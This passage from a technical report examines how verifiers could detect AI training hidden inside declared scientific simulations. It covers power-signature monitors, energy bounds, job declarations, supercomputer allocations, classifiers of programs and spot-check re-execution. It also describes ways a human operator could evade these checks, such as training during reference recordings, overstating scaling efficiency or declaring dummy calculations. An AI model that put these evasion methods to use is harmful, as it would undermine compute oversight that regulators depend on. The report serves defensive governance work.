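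A loud failure produces alarms on honest work. When the recordings contained text generation but no idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier finds out immediately and can record the missing work. The omission may be an honest mistake, such as an inspector forgetting that chips are sometimes idle.

In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and also raises no alarms on declared work. This can happen if the recordings used to set the threshold contain something very different from the work to which the program fitted the model. The threshold then rises so far that training no longer exceeds it. It can also happen if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, because the check then treats training as normal. In one silent failure, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms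 on declared work, so a lack of alarms does not show that the monitor works.

Kimpson suggests that the verifier witness the recordings, under conditions in which the operator cannot train anything, and spread them over several sessions, because behaviour changes from day to day. A reference made from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Kimpson also suggests that the verifier test the monitor by running known training. In the silent failure described above, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while the working monitor flagged all of it.

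Even that test may pass a damaged monitor. Ordinary training looks very different from inference, so the monitor may still detect it while missing training that runs alongside declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would. The verifier can build the check without examples of hidden training, but needs them to test whether it works.

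Kimpson compares the recordings to the templates used to verify nuclear warheads. Inspectors measure the radiation from one warhead, the template, and test whether other objects presented as warheads of the same type give a matching result. The hard part is showing that the template is a real warhead, because if it is a fake, matching fakes will pass.

Unlike warhead designs, many scientific codes are public, so a verifier of simulations could build the program itself and watch it run. It could also record the program running on its own hardware, as Baker and colleagues suggest for AI jobs, although the recordings would have to match the behaviour of the operator's chips. But scientists keep changing their codes, grids and inputs, so a template for last month's climate run may not fit this month's.

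### Would the check work for a declared simulation?

Kimpson did not test a declared simulation, so the detection and false-alarm rates for that case are unknown. The recordings included some non-AI work, such as large matrix multiplications and loops limited by memory speed, but only as undeclared work that the monitor was supposed to flag.

A full simulation could well be harder to record than a chatbot. The recordings have to cover every kind of calculation a climate model makes and its pauses to write results to disk. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged 100% of it, even though the same language model was running on the same chip. A simulation that enters a new phase after two weeks might be flagged in the same way.

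Adding more kinds of work to the recordings should reduce those alarms, but it may also make it easier for training to pass as normal. Even with three kinds of declared work, the scores overlapped slightly. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson did not test the check with a longer list of declared work, such as that of a research centre running hundreds of codes.

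General classifiers have the same problem. Kimpson ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. One caught all the side-by-side training but also labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed the best-hidden run entirely. A classifier trained without recordings of a particular climate model could raise false alarms or miss training, and the verifier would not know which until it had recorded that model.

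A verifier with only a meter for the whole building could still keep a list of harmless rhythms in the power draw. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of simulated data-centre power, suggest copying gravitational-wave astronomers, who discard any signal that coincides with a known instrumental fault. The verifier would need access to the site to compile the list, and training at the same frequency as a listed rhythm could go undetected.

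An alarm from the signature check shows that the chip is running undeclared work, but not whether that work is training. Hidden training, openly run training and non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range, so a higher score does not make training more likely. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. At a research centre, the cause of an alarm could be a student testing a program, a new version of a software library, or a data analysis that nobody thought to declare.

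Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation. Baker and colleagues describe how such an inquiry could escalate. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then check the suspicious chips or jobs more closely. If doubts remained, the two sides could agree to let more people inspect the declarations, and eventually the code. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation.

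### How much hidden computing can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, so a machine's total energy use limits how much computing it can have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing would still be possible after a verifier had read the power meter. This method concerns only the amount of computing, so the verifier does not need to recognise training.

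Let C_d be the number of declared operations and C_h the number of hidden ones, with average energy costs r_d and r_h per operation. Let E_0 be the overhead, meaning energy that does not go into computing. The total is

$$E = r_d\,C_d + r_h\,C_h + E_0$$

The verifier knows E and C_d but not the energy costs. An operation takes more or less energy depending on the number format, the values in the calculation, the distance that data has to travel on the chip, and the voltage. The verifier can object only if E is higher than an honest run could possibly need. If the declared work actually took less energy than that maximum, the operator could have spent the difference on hidden work, so the energy reading allows at most

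$$C_h \le \frac{(r_d^{\,\text{max}} - r_d^{\,\text{min}})\,C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_h^{\,\text{min}}}$$

where ΔE_0 is the uncertainty in the overhead. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's spare time. If the declared work takes up a share h of the machine's peak capacity, and the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast, the hidden work cannot exceed (1 − h)γ times that capacity. The smaller of the two limits applies. More declared work provides more cover in the energy account but leaves less spare time, so the worst case lies somewhere in between.

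Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s. They expressed the result as a share β of the computing that the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
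| Also that hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those of a real language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

In the first row, the meter cannot rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. The share can exceed 1 because the declared work used 16-bit numbers, while the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers at twice the speed. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, the share would be 0.66.

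These are upper limits, which assume that everything favours the operator at once. To see how much could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs with cheating runs that used the same total energy. The cheating runs hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The worst case for a verifier with only a meter and the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity, and protection is weak even at the lower figure.

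Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own hardware helps because it replaces a wide range of possible energy costs with a measurement. The improvement in β to 0.34 assumes that the operator's and verifier's chips differ only slightly and that the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which affects the energy cost because it is tied to voltage. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, β stays at about 1 and re-running achieves almost nothing. An antenna near the chips might be able to detect the clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues write that no method is ready to use.

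The lower rows depend on still stronger assumptions. The third assumes that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two language-model blocks that the team measured, which is reasonable for some training but is not a physical law. The whole calculation also assumes that the meter is genuine and that the declared work ran. A false label such as "climate model" would therefore undermine the bound unless another method had already confirmed the simulation.

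The bound would probably be weaker for scientific work. The table applies to declared work in 16-bit arithmetic, but for a 64-bit simulation on an H100, γ would be about 15, so a little spare time could hold a lot of training. High-precision operations also use more energy, so even a small uncertainty about their energy use could cover low-precision operations. Kimpson and colleagues measured up to 19.5 trillionths of a joule for a 32-bit operation. Ten percent of that is enough energy for nearly four of the 8-bit operations that used the least energy, or about 0.8 of one from the language-model blocks.

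Memory is another difficulty. In tests dominated by arithmetic, moving the data to a different part of memory changed energy use by only 4%, but Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in programs limited by memory speed, which include many simulations. They measured single chips, using the chips' own energy counters, and give no bound for a whole data centre. For now, the method is better suited to testing a declaration that other evidence supports than to finding hidden training on its own.

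### A month on a thousand chips

Suppose a centre has 1,000 H100s and the verifier examines 30 days of use. That is 720,000 chip-hours. The operator declares one large simulation, and the verifier accepts that it explains 600,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the rest could hold

$$120{,}000 \times 1.42 \times 10^{18} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This exceeds the European Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP but is only about a sixtieth of its upper threshold of 10^25. One centre would need the same gap every month for nearly five years to reach the upper threshold, but about sixty such centres training one model together could reach it in a month. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training may make small data centres useful in this way. A verifier would then have to add up the gaps across many sites.

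The missing 120,000 hours may have an innocent explanation. If all the chips were off for five days of maintenance, the power meter would show it. Chips left on but idle are harder to account for by counting hours, but the signature check would help because Kimpson included idling in the declared work.

Even if the operator explains the whole gap, the verifier still has to decide whether the simulation needed 600,000 chip-hours. If the verifier's estimate may be wrong by 10%, 60,000 chip-hours remain in doubt, which is half the original gap and enough for about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Metering chip-hours cannot resolve this doubt, because the chips were busy the whole time. If the operator explains none of the gap, the unexplained total is between 60,000 and 180,000 chip-hours.

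Whether a 10% uncertainty is small enough depends on how much simulation the operator runs. At this one centre, the uncertainty in the simulation's compute is far too small to hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP. For an operator who declares 70 million chip-hours of simulation a year, 10% is 7 million chip-hours, which is enough for the whole run. Random errors across many separate jobs would partly cancel out, but deliberate overstatements of every job would add up.

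### What a science job should declare

For AI training, Scher and Thiergart propose a register with everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, settings, random seeds and checkpoints. A simulation needs an equivalent set of records:

| Item | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code and version, including how it was compiled | Build the same program, record its signature, and look for calculations that serve no purpose |
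| Inputs: the grid or molecule, the starting state, and the length of time simulated | Work out the number of cells or atoms and the number of time steps |
| Chips: type, number and identity | Match the job to meters and make sure that no chip appears in two jobs at once |
| Hours: start, finish, failures and restarts | Compare the declared times with the meter readings |
| Expected scaling: measured speed on different numbers of chips | Estimate how much time the chips spent waiting for one another |
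| Saved states, each with the time it was written | Follow the simulation's progress and measure the cost of selected stretches |

The declaration also has to cover the rest of the machine's time, including idle periods, tests and small jobs. Otherwise the verifier can't tell undeclared training from an ordinary omission.

For a code with a fixed grid, these records allow a simple estimate of the chip-hours H:

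$$H = \frac{N_{\text{cells}} \times N_{\text{steps}} \times c}{3{,}600 \times \eta(n)}$$

Here c is the number of seconds one chip needs to advance one cell by one step, and η(n) is the efficiency on n chips, the share of their time not lost to waiting and communication. The verifier can measure c in a short test.

Take an invented climate model with 2 billion cells and 2.7 million time steps, and let c be 0.28 millionths of a second. With perfect efficiency, the run needs 420,000 chip-hours. At a declared efficiency of 70% on 1,000 chips, it needs 600,000, as in the example above. But if the true efficiency were 80%, it would need only 525,000, leaving the operator 75,000 chip-hours. That is enough for about 10^23 FLOP of training, even though the code, the grid and the number of steps were all as declared. The scaling figures therefore need checking as carefully as the inputs, preferably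 on the operator's machine, because the network between the chips affects them.

An operator may also overstate the amount of work by claiming to have run the same job, or nearly the same job, more times than it did. To counter this, Baker and colleagues propose searching for near-duplicates and requiring them to be rare. But near-duplicates are normal in weather and climate science, where researchers run the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting states (an ensemble) to see how far the results spread. A limit on duplicates would rule out this ordinary research, so the verifier would have to ask for separate saved states from every member of the ensemble.

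Baker and colleagues also consider an operator who declares code containing calculations that don't affect the result, then falsely claims to have run them. They regard this as particularly hard to counter. Reviewers or software tools can search for such calculations, but scientific codes often contain old options and diagnostic routines that look useless to an outsider. Comparing the declared program with the version other research groups use would help for a widely shared code, but not for a program written for one project.

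Saved states can be very large. For AI records, Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator send the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each item, and that the verifier then randomly choose which items to keep. The same arrangement could work for simulations, but the verifier would need to receive each fingerprint soon after the program wrote the state, so that the operator could not prepare the records later.

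### Codes whose cost depends on the problem

The formula works best when every time step takes about the same amount of computation. Many molecular simulations are close to this because the number of atoms stays fixed. Climate models on a fixed grid are also close, apart from regular extra work such as updating radiation. A verifier that has tested such a program on the same machine might well estimate the computation it needs to within 10%.

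Other codes change their grid during the simulation. In adaptive mesh refinement, the program adds small cells where something complicated is happening, such as around a collapsing star, and removes them afterwards. If the grid grows from 1 billion to 3 billion cells, each step takes roughly three times as much computation. Smaller cells usually need shorter time steps too, so the total can rise even faster. The verifier can't read that total off the starting inputs, but can count the cells in each saved state and estimate the computation done in between. This takes more saved states when the grid changes more often.

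Iterative solvers are a harder case. Within each time step, they repeat a calculation until the remaining error is small enough, which might take ten rounds when the equations are easy to solve and a hundred when they are hard. A saved state normally contains the answer but not the number of rounds. The declaration would therefore need to include a log of the rounds at each step, and the operator could overstate them. The verifier could test the log only by re-running some of the steps.

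The total computing time of a large search is easier to estimate, even when the time per item varies widely. A program that tests millions of possible drug molecules may spend a second on one and several minutes on another. The verifier can time a random sample and multiply the average by the number of molecules. If the standard deviation of the time per molecule is as large as the average, a sample of 400 gives the total to within about 10%, with 95% confidence. The same approach works for a long simulation, provided the verifier, not the operator, chooses which stretches to time.

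Adaptive codes therefore need two declarations. Before the run, the scientist gives a forecast and names the quantities that could change it, such as the number of cells or solver rounds. After the run, the operator reports what those quantities were. An honest forecast can be wrong by a factor of two, so if the two reports differ widely, the verifier should check the log and the saved states before suspecting hidden training.

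None of these verification studies measured how accurately an outsider can estimate the chip-hours a scientific job needs. The 10% error in the worked example is an assumption, and the error could easily be several times larger for an adaptive code with few saved states and no log. Even a 20% error on the 600,000-hour simulation would be 120,000 hours, as large as the entire original gap. Computing centres could measure the error with little effort by asking specialists to predict the chip-hours of past jobs from the declared items alone, then comparing the predictions with the billing records.

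## Could a research allocation supply the computing time, and would the computing centre notice?

A single grant of supercomputer time can be large enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the European Union presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk. The US Department of Energy gives researchers time on its largest machines through a programme called INCITE. At least three of its 2026 awards could supply enough computing for such a run if the training were efficient, and two of the three are for physics simulations.

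An honest computing centre would want to expose a user who trained a model on time granted for a simulation. But the checks centres publish mostly cover scientific progress, and many science projects now have permission to train AI models.

### How researchers get the time, and who checks on them

INCITE awards 60% of the available time on Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For 2026 it also awarded time on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. It counts time in node-hours. A node is one of the thousands of computers that make up a machine like Frontier, and it contains several accelerators. OLCF (2026), the centre that runs Frontier, reports that researchers submitted 143 proposals for 2026 and asked for more than 141 million node-hours. INCITE gave time to 75 projects.

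Anybody in the world can apply. Applicants write up to 15 pages on the scientific problem, the methods and codes, the team's qualifications, and why the work can't be done anywhere else, according to slides from INCITE (2026). Panels of scientists review the proposals over four months, while each computing centre judges whether the project is technically ready. For 2027, INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* lists expected awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each of the two large machines, and applicants who want more must explicitly justify it.

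A dishonest applicant would therefore need a convincing simulation project that requires one of the world's largest computers. An outsider would struggle to propose one, but an established research group with a working code could, because its simulation would be genuine.

OLCF's computing policy restricts a project to work within its approved scope and prohibits personal use. A project can run for up to three years. When a team applies for renewal, experts check whether it has reached its milestones. Under INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions*, teams are to discuss any significant change of scope with the programme manager beforehand. Oak Ridge has also required quarterly reports. Under a version of OLCF's *Project Reporting Policy* archived in 2013, a project whose report was a month late could not submit jobs, and after three months its members could not log in.

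These checks should catch a project that produces nothing, but they are much weaker against one that does the promised science in fewer hours than it requested and uses the rest to train a model.

The technical review could help a centre notice disguised training, because applicants describe how well their code runs on the machine. For example, one 2026 project on hypersonic flight reported nearly perfect scaling on up to 512 Aurora nodes. A centre that kept such measurements could later compare them with the hours the project used.

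Besides INCITE, a project could get time through ALCC, another Department of Energy programme, which distributes 10–30% of the time on Aurora, Frontier, Polaris and Perlmutter, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). ACCESS, which allocates time on many US academic machines, leaves much of the enforcement to each project's principal investigator, the scientist in charge. Its *Acceptable Use* policy makes principal investigators responsible for vetting everyone they add to a project and for ensuring that those people follow the rules. That may stop a student from misusing a professor's allocation, but it doesn't guard against a dishonest professor.

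### How much training one award could hold

How much training fits into an award depends heavily on the machine, because nodes differ in the number and speed of their accelerators. The table applies the earlier H100 conversion to each machine, using the chip makers' peak speeds for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Machine | Accelerators per node | Peak of each (teraFLOP/s) | Node-hours for 10^23 FLOP | For 10^24 | For 10^25 |
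|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 6 Intel Max 1550 | 839 | 14,000 | 138,000 | 1.4 million |
| Frontier | 4 AMD MI250X | 383 | 45,000 | 450,000 | 4.5 million |
| Polaris | 4 Nvidia A100 | 312 | 56,000 | 560,000 | 5.6 million |

An Aurora node-hour is thus worth more than three Frontier node-hours for training. Applied to the 2026 awards published by INCITE (2026), the same conversion gives the following:

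| Project | Award (node-hours) | Equivalent H100-hours | Training it could hold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, which openly trains language models | 3 million, Aurora | 15.3 million | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Supernova simulations | 2.45 million, Aurora | 12.5 million | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Quark and lepton physics | 2 million, Aurora | 10.2 million | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Particle simulations of bio-inspired materials | 1.4 million, Frontier | 2.2 million | 3.1 × 10^24 |
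| Turbulent bubbly flows | 64,000, Polaris | 0.08 million | 1.2 × 10^23 |

The supernova and quark projects also have time on other machines, which the table leaves out.

So even one of the smallest awards could supply 10^23 FLOP, and any award in the range expected for 2027 could supply 10^24 on either of the large machines. An award on Frontier would not reach 10^25 in one year, but a project that received 1.4 million node-hours there in each of three years would come close, at about 9 × 10^24.

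AI software is generally less mature on Intel's chips than on Nvidia's, so 40% utilisation may be too high for Aurora. At 20%, the supernova award would fall just short of 10^25, and only AuroraGPT's would still exceed it. None of these three accelerators has hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a developer could not double the speed by using it, as they could on an H100.

The totals also apply only if the project does no science at all. To train a model of 10^25 FLOP, the supernova team would have to divert 56% of its Aurora time, and somebody would probably notice the missing simulation results. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 6% of that time, and one of 10^23 less than 1%. Diversions that small could easily fall within the uncertainty about how much computing the simulations needed.

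Much larger runs would require many awards or the centre's help. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law, would need nearly 14 million Aurora node-hours, more than four times the largest award. Aurora has some 10,600 nodes, so this is about 15% of what the whole machine can deliver in a year. The INCITE and ALCC allocations leave 10–30% of the machine's time for other uses, and a centre that took part in the deception could find enough hours there without a review panel's approval.

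### Many science projects may train AI models anyway

AI training is allowed on these machines. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* supports "simulation, data, and AI approaches", and at least eight of the 2026 awards are mainly for training AI models. AuroraGPT plans to train models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more on general text and code as well as scientific data. A project at Oak Ridge has 750,000 Frontier node-hours to adapt an existing 400-billion-parameter language model to biology. A medical project has already used an INCITE allocation to train models of 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters on veterans' health records, and now plans one of 100 billion.

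Argonne goes further and invites such work. Its AI for Science programme supports large-scale training along with simulation and data analysis, according to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026).

This removes some of the motive for disguise. A researcher who wants to train a model for biology can say so and may well get the computing time. The motive remains for someone whose model would not pass peer review, or who wants to hide it from a regulator.

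It also makes a lie harder to detect, because many projects combine simulation and training. A fusion project with 600,000 Frontier node-hours will run more than a million plasma simulations and train neural networks on the results. Several chemistry projects use simulations to train models that predict the forces between atoms. The centre expects to see training in all these projects, so detecting it in a fusion project would not reveal whether the model is learning plasma physics or English.

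For such projects, a declared AI model for science is therefore now better cover for undeclared training than a simulation, because its computation can match the hidden model's in every respect that a power meter or chip counter records. The two models differ in their data and in what they can do once trained.

### Splitting a run across awards and providers

If one award is too small, a developer could spread the run over several. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe how cloud providers could detect such splitting. They support their argument with two algorithms but no experiments.

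They assume that fewer than ten providers worldwide can host the largest training runs, that each provider verifies its customers' identities and records basic measurements of their jobs, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Only parts of this exist today. Under these assumptions, detection has two stages.

1. The provider compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the rate of data transfer between nodes. A job above all three counts as training. A job above any of them counts as "potentially training".
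2. For each customer, the provider looks at every possible period and adds up the suspicious jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran in parallel while exchanging more than a set amount of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the combined computation crosses the legal threshold, or if it is fast enough to finish a frontier model within a few years.

If C_i is the computation in job i, C the legal threshold, t the length of the period and R the speed limit, the provider flags the customer when

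$$\sum_i C_i \ge C \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{t}\sum_i C_i \ge R$$

The threshold for a single job has to be much lower than C, or a customer could stay under it by splitting the work into smaller jobs. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24.

They argue that disguise can't defeat this method, because adding other work can make training look like a weather forecast but doesn't reduce the number of operations the training needs. That seems right for the largest and most hurried runs. However, the method resists disguise by treating every large, fast job as possible training, including big simulations.

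The 2026 awards show that this method would work badly at a science centre. It counts the operations a job's chips could have done at peak speed. About 550,000 node-hours on Aurora amount to 10^25 operations, the European threshold, and at least 20 of INCITE's 75 projects received more than that on Aurora. All of them could be flagged without having done anything wrong. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay for frontier training, so inspections would be rare. But dozens of research projects receive computing time without paying for it.

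Linking the pieces would also be harder in science. The algorithm starts from one customer's identity, but several research groups working together would appear as separate projects, each with its own principal investigator and approved proposal. To connect them, the centres would have to compare data transfers between projects as well as within them.

Seferis and Fist regard such transfers as revealing because a normal training run exchanges little data with the outside world, but research centres move data all the time. The fusion project expects each simulation to produce more than 800 gigabytes, and the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. Much of the fusion data may never leave Oak Ridge, but many other projects promise to share their results publicly, so one large file leaving the site would not stand out.

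Seferis and Fist recognise that detection could fail if training needed almost no communication between sites. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, with models of up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist consider even a 1,000-fold reduction detectable at frontier scale, because the remaining traffic would still be large and regular. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to what developers can do now. If developers could train parts of a model separately and join them at the end, there might be no regular traffic to find.

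### How centres discovered cryptocurrency miners

People have misused research computers for profit before, usually to mine cryptocurrency. *Taxonomist* (Ates, Tuncer and colleagues, 2018), a study of how to recognise programs on supercomputers, cites two cases involving people who had legitimate access.

A 2014 report to Congress by the Inspector General of the US National Science Foundation describes one case, in which a researcher used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The universities concluded that the mining was unauthorised, and the researcher lost access to all supercomputers funded by the foundation. A 2018 *Washington Post* story describes the other case, in which Russian nuclear scientists used one of the country's most secure computers for mining. According to Russian press reports, security staff noticed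 when the scientists tried to connect the machine, which was supposed to stay offline, to the internet.

The best-known intrusions came in the spring of 2020, when attackers with stolen credentials broke into academic computing centres across Europe. The operators of ARCHER, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, shut out its users after finding a breach on the nodes through which users log in. Several centres in Germany and Switzerland also cut off access. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that one group of attackers was mining cryptocurrency but that the purpose of other attacks was unclear.

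In the Russian case and at ARCHER, the mining came to light through an improper connection or login, not because somebody recognised the computation. A researcher training a model under an approved project would log in normally and would not need a live internet connection once the training data was on the machine. These cases show that trusted users sometimes cheat, but they are weak evidence that a centre would notice undeclared training. Undiscovered cases are also missing from the record.

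Mining differs from training in other ways that matter to a checker:

- A miner can use any number of chips for any length of time, and each hour brings in a little money. A large training run needs many chips working together for weeks, and an unfinished model may be worthless. This makes training easier to find, because it has to be big.
- Mining programs are well known and have no place on a research machine, so a centre can simply ban them. Training uses the same software as approved AI projects.
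- The researcher in the American case earned less than a tenth of what the computing time was worth. A forbidden AI model might be worth far more to its owner than the computing time.

Some defences against cryptocurrency mining wouldn't work against disguised training either. Ates and colleagues mention firewalls that stop miners from receiving updates to the blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency depends. They point out that password cracking, another common misuse, doesn't need the internet, and warn that firewalls can lose small amounts of data in transit, which is unacceptable for scientific work that moves large amounts. Allowing only programs that the centre has compiled would be stricter, but it would prevent scientists from running their own code.

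### Can a centre tell which program a job runs?

Program names are an unreliable way to check a project, according to *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024), because users call their jobs things like "my_job" and their programs "a.out", the default name that a compiler assigns. Jakobsche and Ciorba write that administrators do not know what their users are running. Researchers have instead tried to identify programs from their behaviour or from the program files. The best-documented attempts predate 2025 and were not designed with AI rules in mind.

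Ates and colleagues identified programs by their behaviour. They worked on Volta, a 52-node machine at Sandia National Laboratories, whose monitoring system recorded 721 measurements per node every second, covering memory, processors and network. They left out the first and last 40 seconds of each job and calculated 11 statistics for each measurement, such as the average and the spread. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise each of 11 scientific benchmark programs. If no classifier's confidence score was high enough, the system labelled the job "unknown".

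They scored the results with the F-score, which combines precision P, the share of a label's uses that are correct, with recall R, the share of a program's jobs that receive the right label:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

When the training data included every program and every kind of input, the best classifiers scored 1.000 to three decimal places. An earlier method by Combs and colleagues, which used only power readings, scored 0.931 on the same jobs. Ates and colleagues explain that power readings from different servers are not consistently comparable. The system handled inputs it had not seen, and it usually labelled an unfamiliar program as unknown. It did worst on two programs that solve similar equations, and it tended to confuse them with each other.

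The most important test for detecting misuse, though, did not show that the system could distinguish misuse from ordinary jobs. Ates and colleagues ran five cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker, and the system correctly labelled nearly all of this work "unknown". They also gave it 58,366 ordinary jobs that 28 users had run over six months, and counted "unknown" as the correct answer there too. A centre that investigated every unknown job on Volta would have had more than 300 a day to look at, and could not have used the label to decide which to check first.

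Jakobsche and Ciorba examined the program files using "fuzzy" fingerprints, which security companies use to spot variants of known malware. Similar files have similar fuzzy fingerprints, whereas a normal digital fingerprint changes completely if a single character of the file changes, which makes it useless when scientists keep recompiling their codes. The two researchers collected 5,333 program files of 92 kinds from the University of Basel's computing centre, fitted a classifier to about half of them, and tested it on the rest.

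The overall F-score was about 90%. Most of the information came from the names of functions and variables, which compilers usually leave in the file and change little between versions of a program. But software companies often remove these names to save space or protect their methods. The test also included 852 files of kinds the classifier had never seen. It recognised only 75% of them as unknown and labelled the other 213 or so as familiar programs.

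For AI training, the method's most serious limitation, which Jakobsche and Ciorba mention only briefly, is that it identifies any job running a Python script as Python. Developers write most AI training code in Python, but scientists also use it to analyse data and control simulations, so the label would be almost no help in telling training from scientific work. The fingerprint would have to cover the script and the libraries it loads, and the test included neither.

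Neither study tried to recognise AI training. Volta had no accelerators, and the Basel files were pre-installed programs rather than codes that users compile themselves. Jakobsche and Ciorba planned to test their method on Europe's largest machines and to combine it with measurements of program behaviour. The combination makes sense because a program whose file looks like a climate model should also run like one.

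### Comparing the job with the proposal

The most promising idea in Jakobsche and Ciorba is to check whether a program resembles those normally run under the same allocation. That is much easier to answer than whether a job is suspicious. A team that studies quarks has probably used the same few codes for years, so if its nodes spend a month running Python and reading large collections of text, staff can ask why.

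An honest centre is well placed to detect undeclared training. It can run the telemetry classifiers described earlier on its own readings, and it can see which libraries a job loads and how much data the project stores. Its staff also often know the scientists. One plasma physics team credits experts from AMD, Intel and the laboratories that host Frontier and Aurora with helping to adapt its code to those machines, and Argonne's AI for Science programme assigns its own staff and a postdoctoral researcher to projects. It would be hard to train a large language model for weeks without such a collaborator noticing.

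A big run also gives the centre time to react. On 2,000 Aurora nodes, 10^25 FLOP would take about 29 days at 40% utilisation, so even a centre that compared jobs with proposals only once a week would do so about four times before training finished. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take about seven hours on the same nodes, and the centre might only find it in the records afterwards.

For projects that combine simulation and training, the proposal would have to contain more than a general plan to use AI. Seferis and Fist cite a standard estimate for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. For N parameters and D tokens:

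$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6ND$$

Suppose the medical team trains its 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens (the token count is invented). The run would need 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 540,000 Frontier node-hours at 40% utilisation. The project has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier, so the plan would be believable and would leave 160,000 for other work. If the project had instead declared a 10-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, the training would account for only 54,000 node-hours, and the centre would have good reason to ask about the rest.

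Such a calculation can show that a project has trained too much, but not that it trained the wrong model, because 2 trillion tokens of medical records take the same number of hours as 2 trillion tokens of general text. To check which model was trained, somebody at the centre would have to look at the data or try out the finished model. Privacy rules might allow only a few people to do so with health records.

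## Can re-running part of a simulation show that it was really run?

An operator who declares a climate simulation that never ran has to invent its results. If the declaration includes states saved during the run, a verifier can load one, run the declared code from there and check whether it reproduces the next. If the states were invented, it almost certainly won't. Re-running a small random part of a simulation is therefore good evidence that most of it ran, as long as the verifier can distinguish a fake from the small numerical differences between honest runs of the same program. It doesn't show what else the chips were doing. An old simulation will also pass as easily as a new one unless the verifier supplied part of the input.

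### How the spot check works

Baker and colleagues propose this use of re-execution for physics simulations and other non-AI programs:

1. The operator declares the code, the inputs and a series of checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. Trusted machines load the earlier checkpoint and run the declared code up to the time of the later one.
4. The verifier compares the result with the later checkpoint, then repeats the test on other pairs.

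A job that screens many separate items, such as possible drug molecules, has no chain of states, so the verifier re-runs a random sample of the items.

If the code and data are public, as they often are in climate science, the verifier can re-run part of the simulation on its own computers. Secret work has to be re-run on machines that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider very difficult to arrange.

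The proposal grew out of ideas for checking AI training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would have developers keep a training transcript for each model. It contains the settings and random seed, the data in the order in which the model saw it, and checkpoints of the weights. Re-running the whole transcript would cost as much as the original training, and even an honest repeat would gradually drift away from the original because of noise in the hardware. Shavit therefore builds on a method that Jia and colleagues devised for proof-of-learning. The verifier re-runs only a few segments of k steps, each starting from a recorded checkpoint W_i, and accepts a segment if its own result W′_{i+k} is close enough to the recorded one:

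$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, and the tolerance ε allows for noise. In a simulation, the physical state replaces the weights.

Checking a computation by re-running part of it predates the AI proposals. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* (Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, 1999) describes a way to check whether strangers paid for computing time over the internet had done the work. Each program saved its state at many points. A checker then re-ran the program from a random saved state to the next one and compared the result with what had been saved. The system was designed to catch people who skip work, not those who would put extra effort into a deception. That assumption mostly fits an operator who fakes a simulation to free its chips for training, because the operator is skipping work. It fits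 less well for a state that can prepare the fake on other machines.

### Faithfulness and uniqueness

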